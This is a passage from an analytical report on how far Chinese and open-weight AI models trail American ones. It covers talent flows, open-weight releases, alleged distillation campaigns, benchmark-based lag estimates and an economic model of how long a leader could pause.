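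Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders also get ideas from their followers by reading the papers of DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories. MiniMax and Zhipu both spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, whereas companies that could simply copy what works would need few experiments. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs, as a company that was copying would, but Zhipu did not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

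Employees who change companies take with them details that papers leave out. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that unpublished improvements spread mainly this way. Such moves probably favour the United States for now. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. They still earn about twice as much after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

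The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with most of the fall in the latest year. For China, this means that fewer researchers leave, but also that fewer might bring American experience home. No study estimates the effect on China's lag in months. That would be hard to do because know-how can arrive well before an industry grows, as when British artisans brought cotton spinning skills to France.

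### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release is the fastest legal channel, because the follower gets a model that is already trained. But the weights alone don't show how the developer made them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. A company with only the weights can run the model, adapt it or train another on its answers, but it still needs its own data, experiments and engineers to build a better one from scratch.

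This channel has changed direction. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models begins in 2023 with LLaMA and Llama 2 from the American company Meta. Its four entries for 2026, up to August, are all Chinese, three from Zhipu and one from Moonshot. American developers have also released open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025, but a leading Chinese open-weight laboratory has little to gain from downloading a weaker American model.

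Western companies now learn from Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in a later stage of training. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train models on their models' outputs. Some Chinese licences also set conditions. Moonshot, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by selling access to Kimi K3.

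### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with open weights, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Many investors had read that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI's o1 for about $6 million, and concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

The figure was real, but it covered only the computing used to train V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then developed into R1. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, training took 2.788 million hours of processing on H800s, Nvidia's slowed-down chips for China, or about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. That total includes the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), an extension that let the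 model handle longer texts, and a brief final stage of tuning.

DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips for that cluster alone would have cost about $61 million. The cost of turning V3 into R1 was not included either. DeepSeek later put that cost at $294,000, a figure with the same limits as the first.

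Even so, V3 cost far less to train than GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and which V3 at least matched. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million to train GPT-4, about 18 times as much. That is roughly a fivefold reduction per year, which is fast but in line with the combined effect of cheaper computing and better methods that Pilz and colleagues describe. The comparison is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the GPT-4 figure covers.

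R1 is harder to explain as ordinary progress. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute that went into o1, though the o1 figure is speculative and based on GPT-4o, the older model from which OpenAI probably built o1. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed would have halved in the seven months between GPT-4o and V3, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. DeepSeek's engineering, what it learned from OpenAI's example and errors in the o1 estimate could each account for some of that.

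American officials had another explanation, that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. DeepSeek later said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web.

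### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, described by Google researchers in 2015, the student model learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal those probabilities, but a competitor can still send the model many prompts, collect the written answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the student's answers.

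Distillation is a common technique. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash, and that academics use distillation in research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of service, often through false accounts.

These accusations became much more specific in 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February that others had tried to distil their models, and Google described one attempt that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000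 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model examples of reasoning to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. Like the front companies that bought computers for Moscow, such networks can replace an account as soon as the supplier closes it.

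In June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract about 28 million Claude responses between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In July a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop.

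China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation against Moonshot in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September the ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and distillation "a common practice", the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry was disputing both the facts and whether distillation is wrong.

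Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to their requests and other technical traces, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the firms it accuses and supports tighter export controls. But the Chinese government has published no evidence against the specific claims, and at least some of the campaigns probably took place.

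How much these exchanges improved Chinese models is much less certain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, one such stage for the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference.

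Epoch AI looked at what distillation had achieved elsewhere. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8. One with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Distillation saved an enormous amount of compute on some tests and a modest amount on others, and distilled models tend to do worse on questions that need broad knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several times over, but probably not tenfold.

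A student model can also learn only so much from another model's outputs. Developers now train their best models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its weights are adjusted according to which attempts succeed. The attempts must come from the model being trained, so the follower has to generate them on its own chips. Interconnects therefore doubts that distillation is crucial to the later stages of training at Chinese laboratories. Training on some outputs even makes a student model worse, and finding out which ones help takes research.

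Anthropic's estimate of the effect is far larger. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The midpoints of these ranges imply that distillation cut the lead by seven and a half months. At the illustrative growth rate of 7.5 times a year, that is like giving the followers 3.5 times as much compute. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is consistent with this, but neither figure is a measurement.

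The clearest disagreement is about what would happen if followers lost access to stronger models' outputs. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that these outputs give a follower an excellent start on reasoning, but argues that losing them would not slow Chinese laboratories much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in an April memo that capabilities built on distillation may not last as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies cut off access, the next few Chinese models would show who was right, but the companies may not manage it. Chhabra said Anthropic was already closing millions of accounts a week that helped with distillation.

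A company that distils has to wait for the leader's model, as Soviet engineers had to wait for IBM's computers. Unlike those engineers, it may sometimes surpass the model it learns from, because it can combine that model's answers with its own training. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was for a time better than its larger Opus, probably in part because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

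### Stolen weights and secrets

Thieves who took a leading model's weights could run it without an account, remove its safeguards and train other models on its full output probabilities, which closed services hide. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading closed model's weights, so it is unknown how much capability spreads this way. The nearest public example is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta offered the model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network about a week later.

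The evidence of stolen methods is firmer. In 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for taking trade secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files he took described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres but did not include a model's weights.

The compute formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a follower would gain by stealing the leader's methods. If the leader's unpublished methods make its compute twice as productive, a tenfold advantage in chips becomes a 20-fold advantage in effective compute, and the lag rises from about 14 months to about 18. Stealing the methods would save the follower those four months, and the follower would keep the benefit for every later model it trained.

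A follower that stole a model's weights would immediately gain that model's capabilities. If it learned nothing else from the weights and its own research continued at the usual pace, it would fall behind again as the leader released better models. It would also need enough chips to run the stolen model for more than a few users. A single theft would therefore be most useful just before a crisis, or to a government that wanted one dangerous capability and did not need to keep up afterwards.

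## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight AI models about six weeks to ten months behind the best American ones. Most of the spread comes from analysts using different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. Changing either the test or the rule can double the estimated gap.

### Turning a score into a lag

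A calendar lag runs back to the first day on which the leader scored at least as high as the follower does now:

L(t) = t − min{s : A(s) ≥ F(t)}

where L(t) is the lag on day t, F(t) is the follower's best score by that day, and A(s) is the leader's best score by an earlier day s.

Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, for example, comes from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from several years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, so its lag was 177 days. Among open-weight models, the United States therefore trails China by about three months.

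When the leader speeds up, a follower that stays exactly three months behind falls further behind in points. On the same scores, the frontier rose by roughly 14 points in the 84 days between 9 June and 1 September, and by another 31 in the next 93 days, reaching 368 with Fable 5.2.

The measured lag also depends on which date is used for a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public, but testers had already scored it by 23 October, and using that date would have given a lag of 52 days.

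A follower's score also usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), places the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, between those of two OpenAI models released four weeks apart. Kimi K3 came 5.3 months after the weaker model and 4.4 months after the stronger one.

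### The main measurements

Epoch AI has the longest series. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each model has one underlying capability, c, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore get half the marks. Epoch chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

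For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. This lag averaged seven months from 2023 to late 2025. It was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months (3.5 before rounding). In May 2026 it reported a lag of four months for the year so far. This increase is weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier estimate had a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch had changed its method from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

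The rule for ties makes a bigger difference. In May, Epoch counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If it had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, which makes the lag 153 days. If Gemini 3 Pro and the slightly better GPT-5.2 are close enough to Kimi K2.6 to count as ties, the lag is only 74 days, counted from the release of stronger models on 5 February.

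Epoch's estimated lags of seven months for Chinese models and three or four for open models seem inconsistent, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. They differ mainly because the best open models used to come from outside China. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was on a par with the best closed model, while Chinese developers were only just passing GPT-4. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post, found that counting only Chinese open models made the gap notably larger before July 2024 but hardly changed it afterwards. The seven-month average for China therefore still reflects its larger lag in earlier years.

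Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' hacking skills. The table shows their results beside the others.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
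| Epoch AI, October 2025 | open and closed models | 3.5 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
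| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |

### What a gap of 3 per cent means

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent, again a record low.

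Two months later, on 8 December, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 28 per cent below the best American model's 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). This percentage and the earlier one come from different scales, so the difference between them doesn't show that China lost that much ground in two months.

On some scales a percentage means almost nothing. Stanford's index has used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A model rated D points above another should win a share of votes equal to

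W = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the leader has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the leader should win 56 per cent of the votes. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent without any vote changing.

A percentage gap also shrinks when the test is too easy for both models. Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 158 on the ECI, which is the average gap Epoch found in early 2026. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 154, Epoch's formula predicts scores of 31 and 69 per cent. If the difficulty is 130 instead, the formula predicts that both models score above 98 per cent and differ by little more than one percentage point. Researchers call such a test saturated, and it can make a follower seem to have caught up when it is still behind.

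Measuring the lag in months avoids the arbitrary zero of a scoring scale, but the result still depends on the test. If the leading model passed 98 per cent long ago, a model that scores only slightly lower can be many months behind.

### Public tests and private ones

Open models trail closed ones by less on benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* made about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, it set a threshold at every 5 per cent and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed it to when an open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

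The researchers suspect that some developers of open models tune them to public tests or fail to remove the test questions from the training data. DeepSeek V4 fits that pattern. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

But the gap measured on private tests may be too large. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may configure the models badly. Some of the questions were also not fully private, and OpenAI had access to material from one of the mathematics tests. Both problems would exaggerate the lead of closed models. The researchers still guess that the gap is larger in everyday work than on private tests, because closed developers learn from more paying customers, but they call this speculation.

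Kimi K3 shows how widely a single model's results can vary by task. The day after Moonshot announced it, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

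Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 19 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. None tested cybersecurity or how well a model handles very long documents.

Indexes that combine many tests also gave different estimates. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, according to scaling01. Raschka put it 95 days behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index when its weights came out. The gap was smaller on the Intelligence Index partly because agentic work and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of that index, and Chinese developers had concentrated on both. The ECI also gives more credit for solving hard problems. It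 is the better guide to general capability, though the Intelligence Index may better reflect how well a model handles customers' common tasks.

### Short tasks and long ones

Followers also tend to be further behind on long tasks. AISI gave models 70 narrow cybersecurity problems, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

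AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow problems, but on the network attack it did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best hacking model of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had far fewer of these tests.

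CAISI's first results for Kimi K3 also put it well behind American models at writing attacks on software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But that score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide.

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its Intelligence Index with harder tasks. Complex agentic work now makes up 55 per cent of the score, and tests with unpublished questions or answers make up 60 per cent, up from 45. In a test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent. On real software engineering, the best open model scored 28 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent.

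Huxiu notes that the best Chinese model was four points behind the leader in January and 18 points behind in December. Some of that change comes from the new tests, so the comparison overstates how much further China fell behind.

### Models the public has not seen

All these figures compare released models, but American companies have often had better ones in private. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the company gave some outside organisations access in April. It released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public on 9 June, at least 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview.

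If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as well as Fable 5 on Raschka's index, Amazon's Ergo was 282 days behind what Anthropic had internally, not 177. Chinese companies may also hold back models, which would shorten their true lag. scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly for safety before release, and that this could add about a month to the gap.

To estimate how long Chinese models will take to match the newest American capabilities, scaling01 also extended the Chinese trend on the ECI. In this forecast, the trend reaches the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a confidence band from just under nine months to just over 14. The 11-month estimate is about twice the lag scaling01 measured for Kimi K3.

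### The trend line that reached zero

In June 2026, a widely shared chart plotted how far open models lagged the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a gap that had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag. The line reached zero on 3 December, suggesting that open models would catch up by then.

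Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not believe the forecast. He repeated the exercise for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis published and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months, even though the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The lag on the other 17 measures must therefore have grown by about 0.8 months on average.

On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. On the same day MiniMax released M4, which scored 18 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index and tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro as China's best.

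The forecast failed partly because followers had caught up quickly in one field, where there was little left to gain. It also assumed that the tests and the leader's pace would stay the same. Even the choice of curve makes a large difference. Using the same index a month later, scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves, because scores cannot exceed 100, and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese and American trends never crossed.

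Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) could produce another such forecast. They use data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, timed by how long it takes a person, a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag was

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

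For open models, it was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027, but the June forecast is a good reason not to count on that.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than they were in the spring of 2024, but most of that improvement had come by early 2025. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both public and private tests. By Epoch's count, as of December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag had grown to about eight months. Kimi K3 then cut it to about five months.

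Raschka's lags at release have not steadily grown or shrunk either. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains this as a cycle. A leading company finds a new approach, such as reasoning or agentic work, and jumps ahead until others work out how to copy it. Each new approach begins an era, and the firm found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But it measured the time to match the first closed model of each era, and the leader keeps improving after that. Open models could therefore match the first model sooner each time and still remain as far behind the best one.

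AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had narrowed to between four and seven months by mid-2026. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is within both ranges, so it does not show whether the narrowing continued. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 had concluded in the spring that Chinese models were falling further behind.

In the newest figures, from late October to 8 December 2026, the best American score on the same version of the Intelligence Index rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Some of the difference reflects when the models were released, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new ones in November. Kimi K3 had also fallen earlier, from third place in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026).

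In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. CAISI's tests and the private benchmarks had already shown lags of about that size.

The evidence since early 2025 fits a stable lag better than a steadily shrinking or growing one. The lag is roughly three to five months on broad indexes and more like six to ten on private tests and long tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so if the lag on broad indexes hasn't changed, a Chinese model should match it on them between February and April 2027.

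## What could preserve or widen an AI lead

The lag between American and Chinese models has stayed at a few months since early 2025, although both sides have improved enormously and American companies have far more chips. One explanation is that the further a follower falls behind, the more it can learn from the leader, and the faster it improves. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this effect to estimate roughly how long a leader could stop without losing its lead, and which ways of staying ahead would gain it the most time.

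### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

The formula for catch-up time follows from how the gap closes once the leader halts. If the follower's own research adds a points a month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time,

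T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀/a

where u compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops.

The calendar lag is shorter. A follower keeping pace with a moving leader gains a + δG₀ points every month, so its lag is L = G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only u:

T/L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is close to 1 for a follower that learns almost nothing from the leader, and it rises without limit as the follower relies more on copying. A follower that relies heavily on copying can avoid falling further behind while the leader advances, but it slows down a lot once the leader stops producing anything new to copy.

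If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u must be about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for 3.9 of every 4.9 points the follower gains, or 80 per cent. In a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time, the share is 81 per cent.

That share is sensitive to the two inputs, which are judgements rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project estimated the lag at four to eight months. If catching up still takes 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion accounts for 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag 58 per cent.

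The more a follower can do for itself, the shorter the lead. In the fuller version, a follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader, and learns nothing from the leader, catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower has more chips than the leader had when it did the same work.

The AI Futures Project's own estimates give China about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. Gan's main case assumes a much weaker follower, whose own research runs only at the pace that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. In another of Gan's cases, the follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's pace. Speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so that pace requires about 18 per cent of the leader's compute, which is close to the estimate for China. The follower then catches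 up in 7.6 months. National totals are a crude guide because each country's chips are spread over several companies, but they suggest that 12 months overstates how long China would need to catch up.

An agreement to stop improving models would not fully preserve a lead. If both countries stopped but kept installing chips, the gap on benchmarks would stay the same, but the time the follower would need to close it would fall from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

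### How far a leader can slow down

If the leader slows to a steady ν points a month instead of stopping, the gap moves towards

G* = (ν − a) / δ

A follower gains less from the diffusion of the leader's advances as it catches up, and nothing once the two are level. It will therefore overtake the leader eventually if its own research advances faster than the leader does, but never if it advances at the same speed or slower.

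The follower in the earlier example is 60 points behind and gains 2 points a month from its own research and 8 from diffusion. If the leader slows to 5 points a month, the gap shrinks towards 22.5 points but never closes. At that smaller gap, the follower could catch a halted leader in about seven months, down from 12. A leader that slows can therefore keep its lead but lose much of the time it has to react to a surprise. If the leader instead slows to 1 point a month, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

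In Gan's main case, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86 per cent of its compute on improving its models. This minimum is so low because the follower's own research is very weak. If the follower moves at 42 per cent of the leader's pace, the same formula gives a minimum of about 9 per cent.

### More compute

The most obvious way to stay ahead is to build more data centres than the follower can. The formula for G* implies that this widens the gap a great deal but hardly changes the lag. If the leader in the example quadruples its research compute, its speed doubles to 20 points a month, and the gap grows from 60 points to 135. At the new speed, 135 points is only 6.75 months of progress. The lag settles at

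L = (1 − a/ν) / δ

which can never exceed 1/δ, or 7.5 months in this case, however fast the leader goes.

The compute-ratio formula gives a very different answer. At an effective growth rate of 7.5 times a year, quadrupling the leader's compute advantage adds eight months to the lag. The answers differ because the formula assumes that the follower knows the leader's methods but gets no other help, whereas Gan assumes that the follower copies the same share of any gap, however few chips it has. Neither assumption is quite right. A laboratory needs chips to train a model by a copied method or to distil a rival's model, so a severe shortage should slow diffusion as well as research.

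Recent history fits Gan's version somewhat better. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4 per cent of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, and concludes that the compute gap appears to be widening. The lag has not obviously widened with it. But these figures leave out the smuggled and rented American chips that Chinese laboratories have also used, so the laboratories' disadvantage in compute may have grown less than the figures suggest.

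A leader that relies on outspending its follower could also run out of money or face local opposition to its data centres. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI is growing two to three and a half times a year. They consider the leading laboratories commercially fragile because these companies borrow far ahead of their earnings and depend on investor confidence. They also cite a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months.

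Instead of adding to its own compute, the leader can restrict the follower's. Gan estimates how much several measures would add to the 12-month catch-up time.

| Change to the follower | Added catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Growth of research capacity halved | 1.3 months |
| Speed of own research cut by a quarter | 1.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 2.9 months |

By the square-root rule, slowing the follower's research by a quarter requires taking away about 44 per cent of its compute, which is a large cut for a gain of six weeks.

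Secrecy looks more useful than chip controls in the table, mainly because Gan assumes that the follower gets most of its progress from diffusion. In the simpler, constant-speed version, a small cut in the follower's own research gains time in proportion to the lag, while a small cut in diffusion gains time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the two gains are equal, and a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If diffusion supplies only 41 per cent of the follower's progress, as in the 7.6-month case, a cut in own research gains about three and a half times as much time as the same percentage cut in diffusion. Which policy is better therefore depends on diffusion's share of the follower's progress, which nobody has measured.

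### AI that speeds up AI research

Models now help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. The company with the best model could therefore improve fastest and widen its lead. Anthropic argues that using models in research will make better methods depend more on compute, because more of the research will run on chips.

If progress accelerates, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability. In the example, if AI doubles the speed of research on both sides, then under Gan's formula the lag stays at six months but the gap doubles from 60 points to 120.

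The change is far greater in Gan's scenario. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to cover this range, but the second half takes only about three. If the follower takes the same path exactly six months behind, Gan's equations imply that it trails by 10 per cent of the range six months after the leader starts, 20 per cent after 12 months and 71 per cent after 18, when the leader reaches 1.

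People disagree about whether research has begun to speed up like this. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed figures from inside a leading company, described in September 2026 how AI was accelerating its work. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

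OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, and that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

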